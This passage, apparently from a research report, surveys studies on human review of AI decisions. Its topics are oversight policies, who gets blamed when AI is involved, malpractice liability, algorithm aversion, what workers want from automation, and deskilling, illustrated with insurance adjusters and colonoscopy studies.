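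Ben Green made the most developed case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. His first objection is that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, which the research suggests they mostly can't do. His second is that oversight makes flawed algorithms seem more legitimate than they are. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he argues that these policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency can answer doubts about its algorithm by pointing to the reviewer, and then blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails.

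One reply is that Green's evidence counts against rules that merely require a reviewer, and that a better rule could require proof that the review works. Green's own proposal is similar. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight is effective. The public would then review and approve the justification. For an insurer, the evidence could be how often its adjusters correct the AI's errors and how often they overturn its correct decisions, measured on cases with known outcomes.

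Such a rule would quickly expose the 200-an-hour reviewer, but small organisations rarely have hundreds of cases with known outcomes, and a company that designs its own test can make the planted errors easy to spot. A regulator could reduce both problems by supplying test cases or sending auditors. Measuring reviewers would also have done little about Robodebt, because its central rule was unlawful. Green addresses that kind of failure by demanding that an agency first justify the algorithm itself.

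Lawmakers can also remove the incentive to appoint a reviewer in name only by applying duties whenever AI is used, whether or not a person reviews the decision, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. The drawback is that a bank with careful loan officers has to meet the same notice and explanation duties as one with careless ones.

### The moral crumple zone

A nominal reviewer can also take blame that belongs to others. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

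One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on misleading information from controls that somebody else had designed.

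An adjuster who approves 200 recommendations an hour is in a similar position. Her name is on each refusal, but managers set the quota, a supplier built the AI and somebody else designed a screen that leaves out the plumber's note. If a wrongly refused customer sues, the insurer can truthfully say that the adjuster had the authority to pay, even though she had very little real control over the decision.

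One might hope that making reviewers liable would at least make them more careful. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models why this can fail. An online clinic decides what share of the loss from an error its doctors must bear, *θ*, and the doctors then choose between quickly confirming the AI's diagnosis and making their own. Let *q* be the accuracy of quick confirmation, *h* the accuracy of an independent diagnosis, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost to the doctor of the extra effort. A doctor makes her own diagnosis only if the liability she avoids is greater than the effort:

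*θL*(*h* − *q*) > *k*.

With Xiao's figures of *q* = 90%, *h* = 95%, *L* = 2,000 and *k* = 60, doctors benefit from diagnosing independently only if they bear more than 60% of the loss. But the clinic minimizes its costs by making them bear 40%. Doctors then pay for a large part of the loss from errors while still working in the fast, less accurate way that suits the clinic.

Xiao chose illustrative numbers that make both ways of working possible. If a better AI raised the accuracy of quick confirmation to 94%, the formula would give a threshold of 300%, so even a doctor who bore the whole loss would have no financial reason to check. Liability gives reviewers a stronger reason to check when the AI is often wrong or when mistakes are very expensive.

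Some professionals already expect to be held responsible for mistakes involving AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors surveyed thought the clinician alone would be responsible if something went wrong when AI was used. Most of the others favoured some form of shared responsibility, and nobody thought the developer alone should be responsible. Because this was a pilot survey, it can't establish what doctors in general think. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises research suggesting that the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible.

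### Whom do people blame when AI is involved?

Hospitals are still blamed for errors when they use AI. In the first of two studies in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues asked 299 people, nearly all from the UK, how they would react to a medical error made by an AI alone, a physician alone or the two together. Participants held the hospital most responsible when the AI had acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when a physician had worked with it (5.10) and least when no AI was involved (4.67).

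The second study, with 602 people, compared what the researchers called autonomous, sequential and interactive collaboration. Higher ratings mean people held the hospital more responsible or were more likely to act against it.

| Who was involved in the error | Hospital's responsibility | Likely to complain | Likely to take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
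| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration clearly reduced the blame; ratings for the other two kinds were not significantly different from those for an AI acting alone. The Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, says reactions softened when physicians actively worked with the AI instead of simply relying on it. But the drop in likely legal action compared with AI alone could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.068). Participants were also reacting to imagined events, and far fewer people sue than think they might. Still, if real patients react the same way, a hospital that adds a doctor merely to sign the AI's output may gain little protection from complaints.

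Individual professionals face a different risk, because an AI's correct answer becomes evidence against anyone who overruled it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

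A radiologist who overruled a correct AI fared much worse than one who agreed with a wrong AI, although both had missed the same bleeding. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with the AI. A radiologist who is confident that a flagged scan is normal may order more tests anyway. The patient then bears the anxiety and discomfort, and everybody pays for the tests. The rules on meaningful involvement call for reviewers who are willing to overrule the AI, but fear of a lawsuit discourages them from doing so.

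When jurors learned how many of the AI's "normal" results were mistaken, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding. Keeping good records of its AI's errors could therefore help a hospital defend its radiologists in court as well as improve its reviews.

The order of work may matter too. In a later experiment by the same group, described by Penn State, 282 people judged a radiologist who had wrongly dismissed a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Judging first may therefore protect a professional legally even where it doesn't make her more accurate, as it didn't in the heart-sound experiment. But the scenario can't separate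 the effect of judging first from that of looking twice. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer, so radiology practices have to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

Lawyers once worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following an AI that departed from standard treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German members of the public in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The later study also included German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

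Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, to make the effect of the AI's support easier to see.

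| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised the rating significantly only when the doctor had chosen a nonstandard dose, by 0.76 points. They judged a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice to have acted about as reasonably as one who gave the standard dose with its support. Among the German public, the AI's agreement raised the rating significantly only for the standard dose.

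These ratings measure reasonableness, and a real jury would also hear expert witnesses and a lawyer for each side. The scenario described an AI that the hospital had adopted and used routinely. A doctor who took the same advice from a chatbot on her phone might seem less reasonable.

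## Do professionals accept AI more readily, and worry less, when they keep the final say?

Surveys suggest that most workers want to stay involved in their tasks, and in experiments, people use an algorithm more willingly when they can change its output. There is much less evidence that this control reduces their anxiety. The final say can also leave professionals answering for an AI's mistakes, so they may not want it.

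### How much involvement do workers want?

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all. The researchers collected the answers in the WORKBank database between January and May 2025. For each task, workers rated how much they would want an AI to do it for them if the AI could do the whole task. They also used the five levels of the Human Agency Scale to rate how much worker-AI collaboration the task would need. The table applies these levels to insurance claims.

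| Level | How the AI and the person share the task | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles it alone | The AI settles the claim |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | An adjuster confirms one missing detail |
| H3 | They are equal partners and do better than either alone | The AI checks documents while the adjuster interviews the customer |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed | The AI drafts a report from the adjuster's investigation |
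| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement | The adjuster directs every step |

Equal partnership (H3) was the most wanted level in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2%. This figure is a share of occupations, although Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as a share of respondents. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than a panel of 52 AI experts thought necessary. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly wanted H5.

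Workers still welcomed a good deal of automation. Their average desire for it was above the midpoint of the scale on 46.1% of tasks. Their most common reason for wanting it was to free up time for more valuable work.

These answers don't show who workers think should approve the result. An adjuster could want to investigate claims in equal partnership with the AI and still be happy for it to issue routine payments. Workers were also asked how much collaboration the task would "need", so their answers partly reflect what they thought AI could do in early 2025.

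A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), found a similar reluctance to hand over whole tasks at work. It ran from April to July 2026 and covered 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life. Only 11.1% of responses about work favoured having AI do the entire task, compared with 21.1% for travel and 25.3% for communication.

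Across all nine areas, people trusted a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and both more than an AI alone (3.02). But when people open to some automation described how the AI should do the task, they explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule its work in only 8.8% of their answers. They far more often asked the AI to help them (66%) or to carry out the task (48%), though an answer could count in several categories. Some people may have taken their right to approve for granted, while others may have wanted to take part without signing off on the result.

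### What happens when people can change the output?

Experiments on algorithm aversion measure the choices people make when money is at stake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

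In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. People gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are partly compatible, because most participants in the 2015 study also chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. However, the preference Logg and colleagues found was weaker when people compared the algorithm with their own judgement, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did. Professionals who review an AI's work can compare it with their own judgement and see its errors, so aversion is probably the greater risk among them.

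A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they had some control over its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and were paid for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second experiment, with 816 people, tested smaller adjustments.

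In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. The table shows how many people chose to use the model in each experiment.

| Task | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, first experiment | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) |
| Test scores, second experiment | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
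| Bike rentals | 51% | 74% (up to 50 bikes) |

People wanted some control but cared little how much they had. Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants how the model used temperature, time of day and other facts. This explanation made no significant difference to how many people chose the model (64% with the explanation, 60% without it). Participants saw the explanation only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so a better one might have had more effect.

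In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the test-score model unchanged, adjust it slightly or adjust it freely. The two groups that could adjust the model were about equally satisfied, and both were more satisfied than the group that couldn't. Having been able to adjust it also apparently made people more willing to use it unchanged later. After everyone had learned how large their errors were, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged in the next round, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

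These participants had no professional reputation at stake, and they were changing numbers. An insurer could let adjusters change the AI's proposed payments by up to 5%, but a refusal can't be changed by a small amount. The closest equivalent is a limit on how many decisions a person can overrule. Another group in the first experiment could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, and 73% of them chose to use the model. A limit like that would be a bad idea for claims, because an adjuster who had used up her overrides would have to approve refusals she knew were wrong and would no longer have the authority that regulators expect of a reviewer.

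### When acceptance costs accuracy

In the first round of the third experiment, the people who had to use the model unchanged were the least satisfied, but they were significantly more accurate than those who could adjust it freely. Small adjustments did no clear harm. In the second round, people who chose to make limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who chose the model alone (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who ignored it.

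Letting people change the output can therefore improve accuracy overall even if their changes make it worse, because fewer people ignore the algorithm. Let *u* be the share of people who use it when they can't change its output, and *v* the larger share who use it when they can. Let *m* be the algorithm's average error, *h* the average error of people working without it, and *d* the error that users' changes add. The average error is *um* + (1 − *u*)*h* without changes and *v*(*m* + *d*) + (1 − *v*)*h* with them. Allowing changes reduces it if

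*vd* < (*v* − *u*)(*h* − *m*).

The left side is the harm done by the changes, and the right side is the gain from extra users. In the bike experiment, *u* was 0.51, *v* was 0.74 and *m* was about 80 bikes. The average error was 128 bikes among people who had to use the model's output unchanged or not at all, and 110 among those who could adjust it slightly. If people working alone were equally accurate in both groups, these averages imply that *h* was about 179 and *d* about 5. Allowing limited changes would have remained worthwhile until they added about 30 bikes to the model's error.

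If an employer can make everyone use the algorithm, *u* and *v* are both 1, the right side is zero, and any harm from people's changes is a net loss. Participants who saw every forecast and could change it freely had an average error of 100 bikes, the lowest of the three groups but still higher than the model's 80. Bohlen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), in which human involvement increased the use of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

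So acceptance is a good reason to give people control when they could otherwise ignore the AI, as a doctor can ignore an optional tool. It is a weaker reason when the organisation can build the AI into the process, unless staff know things the AI doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments sometimes improve forecasts when people have such knowledge.

### Does the final say protect jobs?

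In the WORKBank survey, 28% of workers expressed a fear or other negative feeling when asked how they imagined using AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs to it and 16% disliked its lack of human qualities. That is about 13%, 6% and 5% of all workers surveyed. These shares probably understate how common the worries are, because workers weren't asked about their worries directly.

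Keeping the final say directly addresses professionals' doubts about accuracy, because they can check and correct the AI's work. It does less to address worries about job security. Suppose ten adjusters each spend 30 minutes on a claim, and guided review cuts this to six minutes. Two adjusters with the final say could then handle the same number of claims, and the other eight might lose their jobs.

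Shao and colleagues found that workers were less keen to automate tasks when they worried more about losing their jobs, but the correlation was weak (−0.22). It was slightly stronger for enjoyment of the task (−0.28). An adjuster who likes talking to customers may therefore object to an AI that does this for her, even if her job is safe and she approves every decision. Some workers also fear losing their skills, which can happen whoever has the final say.

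### Unrequested help and the fear of looking incompetent

Guided review usually gives professionals advice they didn't ask for. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether this makes people doubt themselves. They asked 761 US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with requested or unrequested help from either ChatGPT or a colleague. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", with higher scores meaning a greater threat to their self-image.

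| Helper | Help requested | Help not requested |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for, whether it came from the AI or a colleague. When they had asked for help, they found the AI more threatening than a colleague, perhaps because colleagues can return favours.

A second study, with 571 workers, tested whether having a choice helps. An AI built into PowerPoint either offered help and waited for an answer or produced a draft without asking. Threat scores were 2.93 for the offer, 2.84 for the unrequested draft, and 2.47 when the worker had asked for help. The difference between the first two was not significant, so being able to decline didn't remove the threat. An adjuster who finds a recommendation already on her screen may feel threatened too, even though nothing happens until she approves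 it.

The effects were modest, and participants only imagined the situation. Someone who receives the same suggestions every day may stop taking them personally. If the reaction persists at work, letting adjusters ask for the AI's view would probably ease it more than adding another confirmation button, but they might not ask when they most need the help.

### When managers can see who follows the AI

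When professionals keep the final say, their decisions create a record of how often each of them agrees with the AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how people behave when an evaluator can see that record. He hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. In each of 50 rounds, a worker chose a category, saw the AI's answer and could switch to it if the two differed. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

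They also knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that 30% of them would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

When their reliance on the AI was visible, workers switched answers in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

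Reassurance didn't stop workers from holding back on using the AI when the specialist could see how much they relied on it. Almog had told all the workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in another session with the same AI. Some of those whose reliance was visible also knew that he had vouched for their track record to the specialist, but they held back just as the others did.

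The workers seem to have worried most about appearing unsure of their own judgement. After the task, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. He had reminded these workers that heavy reliance on the AI might concern employers, which may have encouraged them to choose confidence.

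The workers had some reason to worry. Almog rehired some of them to rate others, and these raters penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they earned more if they chose an accurate partner.

Almog's model explains how such a penalty makes decisions worse. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in her first answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch when *p* is below *κ*. If she expects each switch to cost her as much as a fraction *λ* of a wrong answer, she switches only when

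*p* < *κ* − *λ*.

If *κ* is 85% and *λ* is one third, which is roughly the penalty in those ratings, the threshold falls to about 52%. A worker who is 60% sure of her answer would then keep it, even though the AI is much more likely to be right.

Guided review can create the same incentive. An adjuster who agrees with a very accurate AI on 98 claims out of 100 may look as if she isn't thinking, so she has a reason to overrule it occasionally to show that she is. Her profession may add to the pressure. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interviewee who said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Managers can reduce this pressure by judging adjusters on the quality of their final decisions instead of how often they agree with the AI.

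### Answering for the AI's decisions

Keeping the final say can make it harder for professionals to share the blame when something goes wrong. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in the UK to imagine being a new consultant whose client complains about a report prepared with help from either a senior analyst or an AI tool. Participants reported more regret when the consultant had used the AI. They also blamed the AI less than they blamed the analyst, which left more of the responsibility with the consultant who had chosen to use it.

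The extra regret was smaller when using AI was normal at the firm, whether participants had seen colleagues or a boss using it. An adjuster might therefore worry less about following the AI if her whole department did. But the experiment included only bad outcomes, and participants didn't make the choice themselves. It also can't show whether they would have felt better if the AI had decided alone.

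Professionals who lose the final say may still be blamed for the decision. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The paper describes three roles for AI, each of which creates a different problem for the worker.

In healthcare, the AI assisted clinicians by flagging possible problems on scans or suggesting diagnoses. Clinicians made the decision and were responsible for it. They mainly wanted help checking the AI. One radiologist wanted it to warn him when poor scan quality might make the AI's results unreliable. Experts wanted brief signals, while trainees needed fuller explanations.

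In finance, the AI approved or refused loans, and bank staff told customers the result. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," said one banker. Staff wanted reasons they could give customers and changes they could suggest. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy linked to medical insurance or a natural disaster.

In management, the AI assigned shifts or made recommendations that staff were supposed to follow. A recruiting director had the final say, but overriding the AI meant justifying himself to his team. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Other workers wanted to know why the system kept giving the same people the best assignments, which they couldn't learn from an explanation of a single decision. One restaurant worker also missed talking to managers and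 colleagues, who used to help staff sort out such problems.

Lee and colleagues call the mismatch between power and blame "accountability-authority asymmetry". Their interviews suggest that the final say is most useful to professionals when they can overrule the AI without defending themselves each time. Otherwise, they may be blamed for decisions they had little power to change, and legal liability can make this worse. The study is small, though, and each role came from a different field, so some of the differences may reflect the work itself. It also compares different workers instead of following the same people as their AI systems took on more authority.

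### What should an organisation measure?

Staff who use an AI haven't necessarily accepted it. Yu and colleagues distinguish adoption, a professional's choice to consult an AI regularly, from reliance, how often she replaces her own judgement with its answer. An adjuster might open every recommendation because the software requires it, then ignore them all. The table lists four things an organisation could measure.

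| Measure | What to record | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How often staff consult the AI when they have a choice | Compulsory use hides reluctance |
| Overrides | The reason, and whether the change was right | Staff may approve a bad recommendation to avoid giving a reason |
| Workarounds | Data re-entered until the AI changes its answer, or work done outside the system | Staff may follow the rules only while somebody is checking |
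| Strain | Anonymous ratings of separate worries, before and after the AI arrives | Staff may fear that managers can identify them |

An adjuster's reason for an override is most useful when it shows whether the adjuster had new information or a general distrust of the AI. "The plumber confirmed the date" is information the insurer can add to the AI's data, whereas "I wasn't comfortable" may reflect a problem with the AI or with the adjuster's confidence in it. Asking for reasons only on overrides could discourage them, so the insurer can also ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals.

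Workarounds can reveal objections that staff don't raise openly. One worker told Lee and colleagues that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to doing what they preferred. Records from the week of an inspection would have overstated how willingly staff accepted the system.

A survey of strain should ask separately about worries over losing the job, looking incompetent, being monitored and taking the blame, because each has a different remedy. For example, a promise not to cut jobs won't help an adjuster who worries about being monitored. Interviews can add detail, and Yu and colleagues suggest asking about professionals' background, their view of the AI, the consequences for themselves and the effects on others.

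To find out whether the final say itself reduces strain, an insurer would have to compare similar adjusters with and without it, for example by randomly assigning some to approve every low-risk payment while the AI pays the same kind of claim automatically for others. A small trial could easily miss a real difference. The gap between requested and unrequested help in Harari and Amir's second study was about a third of a standard deviation, and the insurer would need roughly 130 adjusters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

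## Do reviewers lose the skill they need to overrule the AI?

To overrule an AI, an insurance adjuster has to know what a sound claim looks like, and she learned that by deciding thousands of claims herself. If the AI now does most of this work, she may gradually become less able to tell when it is wrong.

Bainbridge saw the same risk for operators of industrial plants, who must diagnose the fault and perhaps run the process by hand when the automation fails. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and automation removes the daily work that maintained them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

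### Losing a skill, never learning it and trying less hard

A reviewer may do badly without AI because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or still have it but put in less effort once they are used to having help. *When AI performs, what remains?*, a research review by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire basic skills during training. The table shows how an insurer might tell these problems apart.

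| Problem | Example | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | An experienced adjuster stops assessing invoices herself | Her unaided results stay low even when she tries hard |
| Never learning it | A trainee has always seen the AI's answer | She does worse than trainees who learned without AI |
| Trying less hard | An adjuster expects the AI to spot problems | Her results recover when she has a reason to concentrate |

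Practice should help with the first problem and better training with the second. For the third, it might be enough to make clear to reviewers that nobody else is checking.

### What happened to the Polish endoscopists?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval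 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, though people sometimes describe it as a randomised trial because the centres were taking part in one. In that trial, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so it is fair to compare patients examined with and without AI in the same period. But the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was between two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed.

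The number of colonoscopies and the mix of patients both changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the later patients were slightly younger. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors had spent looking.

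The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped by 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the fourteen men, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the total fall. The women started with a much higher rate than the men (37.5% against 25.2%), and both groups ended at 22.4%. If the women's higher starting rate was partly luck, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

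Critics also note that other measures didn't decline significantly. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are rare and the study was small, which weakens this evidence. The average number of adenomas of any kind fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, although this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071).

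The results from days when the AI was on raise a further doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived. If they had merely come to depend on the AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. The drop could be due to chance, or the doctors' own searching might have got worse by more than the AI could make up. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection on all days, whether or not the AI was on.

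Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI, which is closer to trying less hard than to losing a skill. They later described their study as a source of hypotheses for other researchers to test.

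### Did later studies find the same thing?

The study closest to a replication found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

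| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their later rate looks higher than their first, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for the patients they saw. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage, but the uncertainty range for their final rate includes about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study also left out smaller polyps, which make up much of the extra detection with AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

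Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against this explanation. It followed doctors at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, even though the centre was still using AI in the others. However, doctors could have improved through ordinary experience in that time, which could have hidden some loss.

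Neither newer study supports a large, lasting loss of skill, but they can't rule out a loss of a few percentage points. All three studies are about spotting growths on a screen. An adjuster's skill in judging whether a customer's story makes sense might fade faster or slower.

### What happens when the help disappears?

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers a task that required an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, those with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the gap in scores was largest on debugging, and that the AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be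 due to chance. Reviewers need debugging skills to find and correct faults in code written by an AI.

The developers were new to the library, so the experiment shows people failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. How they used the AI seems to have mattered. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%, about as well as those without AI. But developers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

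Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people suddenly lose an AI assistant. Their three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, had 1,222 participants. In the fraction experiments, some people could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 11 or 12 problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

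| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested people before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The gap in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

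In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result.

A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so the participants had probably practised less than the others, got used to quick answers or lost interest when the help ended. They also had little reason to persist because their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, whereas an adjuster deciding whether to refuse a $4,000 claim has more at stake.

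In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how much AI help people used by changing how much of their score they gave up for it. The 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in the right order. During the 20-minute middle phase, some could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI tell them where one object belonged. Others had to give up nearly twice as much for the same help, and the rest had no AI.

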